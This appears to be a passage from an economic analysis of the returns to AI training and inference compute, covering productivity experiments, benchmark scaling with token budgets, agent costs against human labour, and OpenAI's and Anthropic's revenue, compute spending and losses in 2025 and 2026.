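R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets the steepness. Suppose R₀ is 20 per cent, A is 80 per cent, M is 10,000 chip-hours and B is 1. The model then solves 25 per cent after 1,000 chip-hours, 50 per cent after 10,000, 75 per cent after 100,000 and 79 per cent after a million, so the last 900,000 chip-hours add four or five points.

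A lab in the middle of the curve may not know that it is near the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that most academic training runs stop well before performance levels off, and that a formula with no ceiling fits them as well as one with a ceiling. Both formulas gave reliable forecasts in mathematics up to about twice the compute used so far, but did worse in coding and planning. The industry plans in multiples of ten, so forecasts to twice the compute are short-range. But a ceiling on one set of problems need not limit the method, because a lab can move on to harder problems once its model has solved the easy ones.

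### Compute or better algorithms?

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and Kaplan's co-author in 2020, said that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many far fewer (reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁶, according to Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). Anthropic therefore trained much more capable models than GPT-4.5 with around a quarter of its compute or less. According to Du, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took less than a hundredth of GPT-4.5's compute and cost $5.4 million to train, compared with $340 million for GPT-4.5.

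*My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, guesses that better algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress. But researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which also use compute, so much of that progress depends on energy too.

Judging by Anthropic's numbers, experiments may use much more energy than final training runs. On the chip assumed above, 10²⁶ operations take about 70,000 MWh. If Anthropic averaged around 3 GW in 2026 and devoted 60 per cent of it to research and training, that work used more than 10 million MWh over the year. A dozen final runs of 10²⁶ operations each would account for less than a tenth of that. Even if this estimate for the final runs is several times too low, a large part of the energy classed as training would still go to experiments.

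That makes a lab's return harder to estimate. A discovery that halves the cost of training is very valuable, but rivals can copy it, leaving the lab that paid for the experiments with only part of the gain.

### What better models do for people at work

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two experiments that link training compute to people's work. In both, participants were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of 13 language models.

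Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited 300 professional translators to turn short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Three experienced translators graded each translation out of seven, and high grades earned a bonus. Merali (2025), in a second paper with the same main title, gave consultants, data analysts and managers tasks such as revising a report or testing a statistical claim. A good grade raised their pay from $15 to $30.

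| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | More than 500 |
| Average task | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time, per tenfold compute | 12.3% less | About 6% less, but uncertain |
| Quality, per tenfold compute | 0.25 points higher | No change |
| Pay per minute | 16.1% higher per tenfold compute | About $0.44 higher per year of model progress |

Each tenfold increase in training compute saved the slower half of translators 21 per cent of their time and the faster half 5 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 12.3 per cent comes from a regression on time in seconds. Its regression on the logarithm of time gives about 9 per cent.

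The second experiment's estimate for compute is much weaker. With a p-value of about 0.31, it is compatible with anything from a 16 per cent saving in time to a 6 per cent slowdown. Merali's finding that tasks took 8 per cent less time for each year of progress in models, from all causes, is better supported. The paper attributes 56 per cent of this to compute and 44 per cent to algorithms, but the split depends on the uncertain compute estimate, so it is weak evidence against the essay's figure of 60 to 80 per cent for algorithms.

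On analytical tasks, the grades for the models' unaided answers rose by half a point for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best scored above 6 out of 7. People working without AI averaged 3.5. People working with AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they used, so those with the strongest models handed in worse work than the model would have produced alone. A company that only gives its staff a better chatbot may therefore see little of the improvement that comes from extra compute.

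A small saving in time can still pay for a lot of training. If an hour of work is worth $50, a 6 per cent saving is worth $3. At that rate, the savings would cover the $340 million cost of a training run like GPT-4.5's after about 113 million hours of work, or a year's work by 57,000 people. Those savings go to users, though, and the lab receives only what it can charge them.

Both experiments are limited as evidence of what the next tenfold increase in compute would be worth. They assigned models to people at random, but models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and better designed, and thirteen models are too few to separate these causes. The "pay" follows the experiment's bonus rules rather than a market price. The second experiment gave people an ordinary chatbot with little access to tools, and the gains on tasks that needed several tools were too small to distinguish from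 zero, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

Short tasks also can't show the kind of threshold that caused the jump in the earlier table. A person stayed in charge of every task, so neither experiment could show when a model can take over a whole job or whether it stays reliable over several days of work.

Merali nevertheless extrapolates to the American economy and predicts a productivity gain of 20 per cent over ten years. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects (19.9 per cent) by labour's share of costs (57 per cent) and by a 175 per cent rise in productivity on those tasks. But the last factor should be the share of labour cost saved, which is 64 per cent when a worker becomes 2.75 times as productive. Using 64 per cent gives a gain of about 7 per cent, or somewhat more if people respond by doing more of the tasks that have become cheaper.

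### Do expensive models sell for more?

If customers value what extra training adds, models that cost more to train should sell for more. Du compared 18 models and found that a 1 per cent higher training cost goes with a 0.432 per cent higher price per token. At that rate, a model that costs ten times as much to train would sell for 2.7 times as much per token.

This correlation is fragile. Training cost explains only 22 per cent of the variation in prices, and the p-value rises from 0.05 to 0.07 with more cautious standard errors. The correlation may arise because well-known companies both spend more on training and charge more for everything they sell. When Du allows for differences between vendors and for model size, the elasticity drops to 0.129, so a tenfold increase in training cost is associated with a price only 35 per cent higher. Even that estimate is unreliable, because with only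 12 models from nine vendors, there are almost no models from the same vendor to compare.

The link has other possible explanations. A larger model costs more to train and to run, so its price would be higher even if customers saw no difference in quality. A lab may also spend more on a model because it already expects to sell it at a high price. The training money is already spent by the time the model goes on sale, and the lab can't make customers pay more to recover it.

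A model can cost much more than a more capable one. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens, about 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Within months it was selling o3 for $10 per million, and o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the capability index.

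## How much does more computation at the time of use buy?

o3 outscored GPT-4.5 partly because it reasons at length before it answers. Once a lab has trained a model, the user or provider can still choose how much electricity to use on each question. Because this choice recurs with every task, whereas a training run happens once, the return to extra inference could matter more to AI's future energy demand than the return to training.

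### Longer reasoning, more attempts and teams of agents

The simplest way to use more computation is to let the model write more tokens before its final answer. The model reads its earlier tokens as it produces each new one, so it can work out intermediate results, notice a mistake and start again. An agent does this for longer, running programs or reading files between periods of reasoning.

A provider can also run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best attempt. The attempts are independent, so they can run at the same time on different chips. In a team of agents, several copies of a model work on different parts of a job, each for hours or days, and build on one another's results.

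### Attempts that a computer can check

Suppose one attempt at a programming problem succeeds with probability p, and a reliable test shows whether it worked. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and therefore:

**Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

With p = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Added by the last attempt |
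|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 points |
| 2 | 19% | 9 points |
| 5 | 41% | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 65% | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 88% | 1.4 points |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.06 points |

If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the fiftieth adds less than a hundredth as much to the overall chance of success as the first, because an earlier attempt has almost certainly succeeded by then. Yet every attempt uses about the same amount of electricity. A provider can avoid this waste by making the attempts one at a time and stopping when one works, which takes ten attempts on average.

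If an attempt costs $1 and a solution is worth $20, each of these attempts brings in $2 on average, so a provider that runs them one at a time should keep going until one succeeds. If it has to launch them all at once, it should stop at seven, because an eighth would raise the chance of success by only 4.8 percentage points, worth 96 cents. Running attempts in sequence saves energy but takes longer.

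In a July review of ways to measure AI ability, METR (2026) describes cost-of-pass, the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. In this example, it is $10. METR also points out that going from 95 to 100 per cent reliability can be worth far more than going from 40 to 45. Some researchers therefore count the nines in the success rate, so 90 per cent has one, 99 per cent two and 99.9 per cent three. Under the formula, every 22 attempts add another nine, so the returns may not diminish at all for a user who needs near certainty.

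Real problems don't all have the same p. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct try to fix 300 faults in real software, and checked the results with each project's own tests. One attempt per fault fixed 15.9 per cent, five fixed 29.6 per cent and 250 fixed 56 per cent. If p had been 0.159 for every fault, five attempts should have fixed 58 per cent and 250 practically all of them.

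The formula fails here because some faults are easy for the model and others are almost impossible. If the model consistently misdiagnoses a fault in the same way, another attempt is unlikely to fix it. Suppose p is 0.2 for half of the problems and zero for the rest. The average is still 10 per cent, but no number of attempts will solve more than half. Each failure also makes it more likely that the problem is impossible. If an attempt costs $1 and a solution is worth $20, the provider should now give up after five failures.

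Repeated attempts can still be good value. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole set, or about 12 cents per fault fixed. One attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, fixed 26.7 per cent for $51, or 64 cents per fault fixed. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison shows that a cheap model with a good test to check its attempts can beat a stronger model without one.

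### Answers that nobody can check

Without a test to identify correct answers, some other method has to choose among the attempts. Brown and colleagues studied this using mathematics problems and a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 82.9 per cent of problems. With 10,000, this rose to 98.4 per cent. But when the researchers picked the final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the same hundredfold increase in computation raised the share of problems answered correctly at most from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

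Majority voting fails when a model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If the model gives the right answer in 10 per cent of attempts and the same wrong answer in 30 per cent, the right answer may win a vote among five attempts by luck, but it will almost never win among a thousand.

A test that sometimes makes mistakes causes a different problem. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If p is 10 per cent, 31 per cent of the answers it accepts are wrong, and if p is 1 per cent, 83 per cent are. More attempts don't help, because they also produce more wrong answers that the test accepts. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of their software problems had tests that could pass a solution on one run and fail it on another.

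Newer models still benefit from having their answers checked. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 answer each question up to 999 times. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, repeated answers raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't.

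Even the 9.3 is a favorable figure, because the researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right. A customer who doesn't know the right answer would have to guess which of them to use.

### How scores rise with larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested models with far larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. The last column of this table gives the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in tokens, assuming that multiplying the budget by the same factor always gives the same gain.

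| Test | Type of work | Token limit | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 |
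| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small only because its limit rose by just 37 per cent. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models. On HealthBench, using more than 600 times as many tokens produced almost no gain.

A constant gain per tenfold increase in tokens is a steeply diminishing return on energy. If FrontierMath scores kept rising at the same rate, the next 11.7 points would take 90 million extra tokens per problem instead of nine million. o3 showed a similar pattern in December 2024, when it scored 75.7 per cent on a set of visual puzzles and 87.5 per cent with 172 times the compute, according to figures that Willison (2024) quotes from François Chollet, who designed the test. The extra compute roughly halved the share of points the model missed. ARC Prize's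 *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) explains that the larger run used 1,024 samples per puzzle instead of 6.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models can solve harder tasks and solve them more often when they have a large token budget, but reductions in tokens per solved task were less consistent. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports how a larger budget affects the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would take. The best models could do cybersecurity tasks of about 2 hours with 80 per cent reliability when allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours when allowed 50 million.

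For some work, a company might gain nothing from a slightly bigger token budget but a lot from a much bigger one. AISI estimates that one simulated attack on a computer network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An attempt that stopped at 20 million would have used two thirds of the electricity of a 30-million-token attempt without completing the attack.

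### Is an hour of AI work getting dearer?

METR gives each model a time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model completes it half of the time. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord used METR's data to calculate hourly costs in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He divided the budget a model needs to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon, so an "hour" is an hour of the human work the model replaces.

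A human software engineer costs $120 an hour in this data. At their cheapest points, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. They became more expensive on longer tasks:

- Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the point where a bigger budget stopped helping much.
- GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks.
- o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could manage.

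Ord finds moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially as models take on longer tasks. As Ord notes, the OpenAI prices are doubtful because METR estimated them from the prices of an earlier model, o1.

Ord's method also tends to overstate the cost, because the budget in METR's curves is the most a model may spend on each task, not what it typically spends. Suppose a model finishes most two-hour tasks for $2 but needs $20 for the eight-hour tasks it can do. Raising the limit from $10 to $20 adds successes on the long tasks and lengthens the average horizon a little, say to two and a half hours. Ord's method would then give $8 an hour, although the typical two-hour task still costs $1 an hour. The AISI result has the same limitation. The token limit grew 20-fold for a sevenfold gain in task length, but models don't use the full limit on every task.

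The number of tokens models need for tasks they complete is a better guide. AISI finds that the fewest tokens any model needed for a task rise with the time a human takes, raised to a power of 0.7 to 1.0. By this measure, longer tasks need the same number of tokens per hour of human work, or fewer. At a power of 0.7, a task that is twice as long takes 62 per cent more tokens, which is 19 per cent fewer per hour, while at 1.0 the tokens per hour stay the same.

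AISI's own round numbers, however, suggest that tokens rise much faster than task length. AISI puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week-long task at billions. A working week is about 2,400 minutes, so tokens rise roughly a million-fold while task length rises about 2,400-fold. The fitted range deserves more weight because it is based on 289 tasks, but it covers only the success that used the fewest tokens on each task and leaves out the tokens spent on failures.

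The price of doing a given task is falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test has dropped by a factor of five to ten each year. It also finds that much of the progress in top scores came from using more expensive models. A task that costs $1,000 when a model first manages it might therefore cost $100 to $200 a year later, but by then companies may be spending $1,000 on a harder one.

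Some very long tasks already look cheap to do with AI compared with human pay. In MirrorCode, a test built by Epoch AI and METR, a model has to recreate a whole program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days, and estimates that the hardest programs would take a human engineer weeks to months. A month of work at Ord's $120 an hour would cost about $19,000. Electricity would account for less than $200 of the $2,600 at the 7 per cent share in Epoch AI's data-centre model. But the best model solved only 56 per cent of the programs, so some runs produce nothing usable.

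### Where people are still the better investment

Even if an hour of AI work costs little, a company may get less value from each hour it adds. In a second July study, METR (2026) compared agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model the fastest. METR interviewed two leading contestants and analysed their contributions, and estimated that people take about 16 hours to cut the training time by 1 per cent, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

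METR then gave six models budgets of up to $10,000 each, including the cost of the chips for their experiments. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, cut the time by about 1.5 per cent. It was ahead of a person with the same budget until it had spent $3,300. It gained only another 0.1 or 0.2 per cent from the remaining $6,700, while a person would have gained about 2.7 per cent.

The $3,300 crossover depends heavily on how much the same gains are estimated to cost people. It would be $120 if a 1 per cent gain cost them $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. The setup was also wasteful. The agents had 32 chips the whole time, so experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs. METR thinks a better setup would have saved money without making the final improvement much larger. The contest's maintainer thought most of the agents' changes were "fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted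 changes accounting for only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain.

People also have to check whether an agent has done its job. Sarah Friar argues in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, oversight and errors. Suppose an agent costs $10 per attempt at a job that would take an engineer two hours, and it succeeds half of the time. If the engineer is paid $120 an hour and needs 20 minutes to check each attempt, every attempt costs $50 in total and every success $100, compared with $240 for the engineer to do the job. If the agent succeeded only a fifth of the time, each success would cost $250, more than having the engineer do it.

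In this example, $80 of the $100 pays for checking. Free electricity would hardly change the total, but an automatic test that replaced the engineer would cut it to $20. Most of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that most jobs aren't like that, and reports that agents did worse on messier tasks.

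### The same model with a better memory

ARC-AGI-3, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of simple video games with no instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores higher by using fewer moves. In July 2026, OpenAI tripled the score of one of its models without changing the model (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

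The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest parts. OpenAI kept the reasoning from move to move and used "compaction" instead of deletion, so that the model summarises earlier play and continues from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

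The score per output token rose about 17-fold, more than a new generation of chips usually delivers. If output tokens account for most of the electricity use, the score per megawatt-hour rose by a similar factor, which shows how much electricity bad software can waste. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool already used both settings, so the result doesn't mean that the company's customers got 17 times as much for their money.

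OpenAI ran this comparison itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect with a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost on a private set of games at several settings for how much the model reasons before each move:

| Reasoning setting | Standard test software | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
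| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

More reasoning per move generally made the whole test cheaper, probably because a model that plans badly makes more useless moves, each of which takes computation. Using more energy per move can therefore reduce the total energy needed to finish the job.

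People were still far cheaper at these games. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. At that rate, the $18,817 spent on the best score would have paid for more than 1,400 attempts, many more than the number of games in the test. But with the memory features and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

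Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Anthropic reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. It doesn't report the energy used or the cost.

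The agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, using an average of roughly 200,000 output tokens per theorem. Lean rejects a faulty proof immediately, so an agent could retry as often as necessary, and the others could safely build on any proof that passed. This is as close as real work comes to the conditions the repeated-attempts formula assumes.

The first attempts failed despite a large budget and a perfect checker. The agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, moved them to Prove2Me, a platform his group at Columbia University had helped to design. It mapped which theorems depended on which, so that agents could see what to prove next, and let them search for results others had already proved. Work from the failed attempts makes up only about 7 per cent of the substantive lines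 in the final proof.

The project quickly completed a formalisation that mathematicians had expected to take years, and it made the proof more certain. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to do the same work, called the result extraordinary and said the proof was robust enough for others to build on. But The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, since everyone already accepted that the theorem was true.

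The proof's value per megawatt-hour is therefore hard to state, even in principle. Anthropic gave the proof away, so it earned no direct revenue. The benefit goes to mathematicians who reuse the 29,500 theorems in the final proof, or who now expect to check other long proofs in the same way.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, another Anthropic researcher, does give a price. For $20,000, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. It can build the core of the Linux operating system. The same money would pay an engineer at $120 an hour for about four weeks, which is very little time for a program of that size. But good compilers are available for free, so the low cost of producing this one is weak evidence of what a buyer would pay for it.

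## Has AI revenue kept pace with spending on compute?

A low cost per task doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for more tasks. Company accounts are better evidence, because they show how much revenue has grown as AI companies added compute. The revenue elasticity of compute is the percentage rise in revenue that accompanies a 1 per cent rise in compute. For large changes:

**Revenue elasticity = ln(revenue after ÷ revenue before) ÷ ln(compute after ÷ compute before)**

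If the elasticity is one, twice the compute comes with twice the revenue, and the next megawatt-hour brings in as much as the average one. If it is 0.5, twice the compute comes with 41 per cent more revenue, and the next megawatt-hour brings in half the average. Multiplying the average revenue in company accounts by the elasticity would therefore give the marginal revenue that matters for allocating power, but only if the extra compute caused the extra revenue.

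### OpenAI's three data points

Friar gives OpenAI's capacity and annualised revenue at the end of each of three years. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so in a growing company it exceeds the year's actual sales. OpenAI's sales in 2025 were $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

| End of year | Capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
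|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 GW | Over $20 billion | $10.5 billion |

Capacity grew 9.5-fold and revenue tenfold, so the elasticity of revenue with respect to capacity is ln 10 ÷ ln 9.5, or 1.02. The first capacity figure is rounded and could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so the elasticity could be between 0.9 and 1.1. Each added gigawatt came with about $10.6 billion of revenue a year, close to the $8.5 to $11 billion a year that a gigawatt costs its owner.

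Shulman estimates that revenue in the computer industry grows by a fifth of a doubling for each doubling of compute, an elasticity of 0.2. At that rate, OpenAI's revenue would have grown from $2 billion to only $3.1 billion.

Shulman was describing a whole industry over decades in which the price of an operation collapsed, whereas OpenAI's series covers two years of one young company's growth. Shulman also meant computation, while Friar counts electrical power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts OpenAI's capacity into an equivalent number of H100 chips, about 100,000 at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Using that 17-fold rise, the elasticity is 0.8, which is still four times Shulman's figure, though nobody knows how long it will last.

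### Did the compute cause the revenue?

Friar writes that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought in customers faster. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a company that always spent 80 per cent of its revenue on compute would see revenue and compute spending grow at the same rate even if the compute did nothing for sales. Friar acknowledges that revenue pays for the next round of compute and that capacity sometimes exceeds usage. At those times, more compute could not have raised sales.

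OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research, which can raise revenue only later, by producing a better model. The models also improved, so customers in 2025 were paying for a better product than in 2023.

Anthropic's growth shows how much model quality affects revenue. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but its compute bill for that quarter was only about twice the quarterly average for 2025. Anthropic started the year with about three quarters of OpenAI's compute capacity, yet by the second quarter it had 70 per cent more revenue than OpenAI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents passed a critical threshold when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 late in 2025.

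The elasticity also depends on how one counts compute and over what period:

| Company and period | Measure of compute | Growth in compute | Growth in revenue | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | Electrical power | 9.5× | 10× | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, same period | H100 equivalents | 17× | 10× | 0.8 |
| OpenAI, 2024 to 2025 | Spending | 2.4× | 3.5× | 1.4 |
| OpenAI, 2025 to 2026 | Spending | 3.1× | 2.7× | 0.9 |
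| Anthropic, first nine months of 2025 to same months of 2026 | Spending | 4.3× | 13× | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, second to third quarter of 2026 | Spending | 1.8× | 1.5× | 0.7 |

OpenAI's spending figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports that Epoch AI uses. The 2026 row uses the $50 billion that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified the company would spend on compute. Its revenue figure assumes that fourth-quarter revenue matches the $50 billion annual rate OpenAI had reached by autumn. The Anthropic figures come from the company's stock-market filing, as reported by the research firm Sacra.

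Anthropic's elasticity may have fallen below one, to 0.7, because compute became more expensive, not because the company lacked customers. The 0.7 would be a bad sign for the next unit of compute if the whole increase in spending had bought more chips, but third-quarter spending included $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. If that compute cost twice the normal price, and Anthropic had used none in the previous quarter, the amount of compute grew by only a third and the elasticity measured against that amount was about 1.4.

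Progress in chips and software has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. An elasticity based on how much agent work the machines can do would therefore be lower than one based on operations or power.

### From $30 billion to $130 billion

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. You and Bye calculate that revenue would grow 7.5-fold in a year if this latest rate continued. They also point out that the two companies count sales through cloud companies differently, so the total mixes two methods.

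The difference in how the two companies recorded cloud sales explains only part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that sales through cloud companies made up 20 to 25 per cent of Anthropic's inference revenue in 2025. If that share still held in July 2026, and Anthropic had recorded only a fifth of those sales, as OpenAI used to, its annualised revenue would have been $52 to $55 billion instead of $65 billion. That is still well above OpenAI's figure of just over $40 billion.

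Growth has slowed since then. Sacra estimates that Anthropic reached $80 billion at the end of October. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors it ended September at roughly $50 billion. The combined total of $130 billion is 24 per cent higher than in August. If that pace held for three more quarters, the total would grow about 2.3-fold in a year.

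OpenAI's revenue may have stopped growing. The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, put the company's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below its internal outlook for the quarter. The figure was the same two months earlier. Two months is a short time, and the companies' definitions of annualised revenue can shift, but growth of 7.5-fold a year would have raised revenue by 40 per cent over that period.

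### The loop from revenue to compute

Friar calls the relationship between compute and revenue a flywheel. Compute is used for research, the research produces better models that attract customers, and their money buys more compute. Whether this loop can sustain itself depends on the elasticity.

Suppose a lab has steady revenue and always spends the same share of it on compute. Then an investor pays to double its compute for one year. In later years, the lab has to pay for compute out of its own revenue again:

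| Elasticity | Compute in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2.71 | 3.31 |

At Shulman's elasticity of 0.2, nearly all of the boost is gone a year after the money runs out. At an elasticity of one, the boost lasts, and above one, it grows. For real labs, chips also get cheaper, and discoveries made with this year's compute remain useful next year. The loop can therefore continue at an elasticity somewhat below one, so it matters a great deal whether the figure is 0.8 or 0.2.

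Dylan Patel says that if a lab earns $50 from $10 of inference compute, it can put the other $40 into training. Early models such as GPT-4 sold for less than they cost to run, so investors had to pay for the training.

### A larger share of the world's compute

So far, the labs have been able to grow faster than the world's supply of chips. In its May analysis, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta, the total was probably less than half. The rest ran smaller companies' models, video and image generators, and social media recommendation systems, among other things.

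OpenAI's computing power was quadrupling each year, while the world's was tripling. If two labs start with 20 per cent of the world's total and these growth rates continue, their share reaches 40 per cent in about two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. Dylan Patel expects a faster rise, with the two companies taking about a third of new compute in 2026 and 40 to 50 per cent in 2027.

One company's figures can overstate what the whole industry earns from more compute, because a company can gain compute without adding to the world's total, as Anthropic does when it rents a site from SpaceX.

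Buying up the rest will also cost more. Dylan Patel thinks the labs would have to pay $25 to $50 million a year per megawatt, instead of $10 to $15 million, to take 70 per cent of the world's compute in 2028. At $50 million, even Anthropic's best revenue per megawatt would leave nothing for staff or research. Epoch AI calculates that once the labs use most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling their own compute only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending every year.

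### Profits and losses at the two labs

In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in $2.5 billion. In the same months of 2026, it spent $18.8 billion and took in $33.2 billion, and its operations generated $6.6 billion of cash. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent for the third quarter, down from 19 per cent in the second. This measure excludes stock-based pay and the donations. The company had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter, but nearly all of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, so it is little evidence of whether the spending on compute is profitable.

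OpenAI is in a much weaker position. Its revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue. Its margin improved from −150 to −109 per cent because revenue grew by almost half while costs grew by about a quarter. OpenAI would break even in about a year if both kept growing at those rates, but not if revenue stayed at November's level.

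OpenAI needs funding to cover those losses. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports that it has $750 billion of computing commitments through 2030 and has cut its fundraising target to $20 billion.

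Anthropic has committed to spend even more, about $895 billion in total. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of that is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about $447.5 billion is due before 2031. This leaves an average of $116 billion a year from October 2027 through the end of 2030. In the third quarter, not counting the donations, Anthropic spent 57 cents on staff and other costs for every dollar it spent on compute. If that ratio holds and most of the commitments are for compute, it will need revenue of around $180 billion a year to break even, more than twice its October rate.

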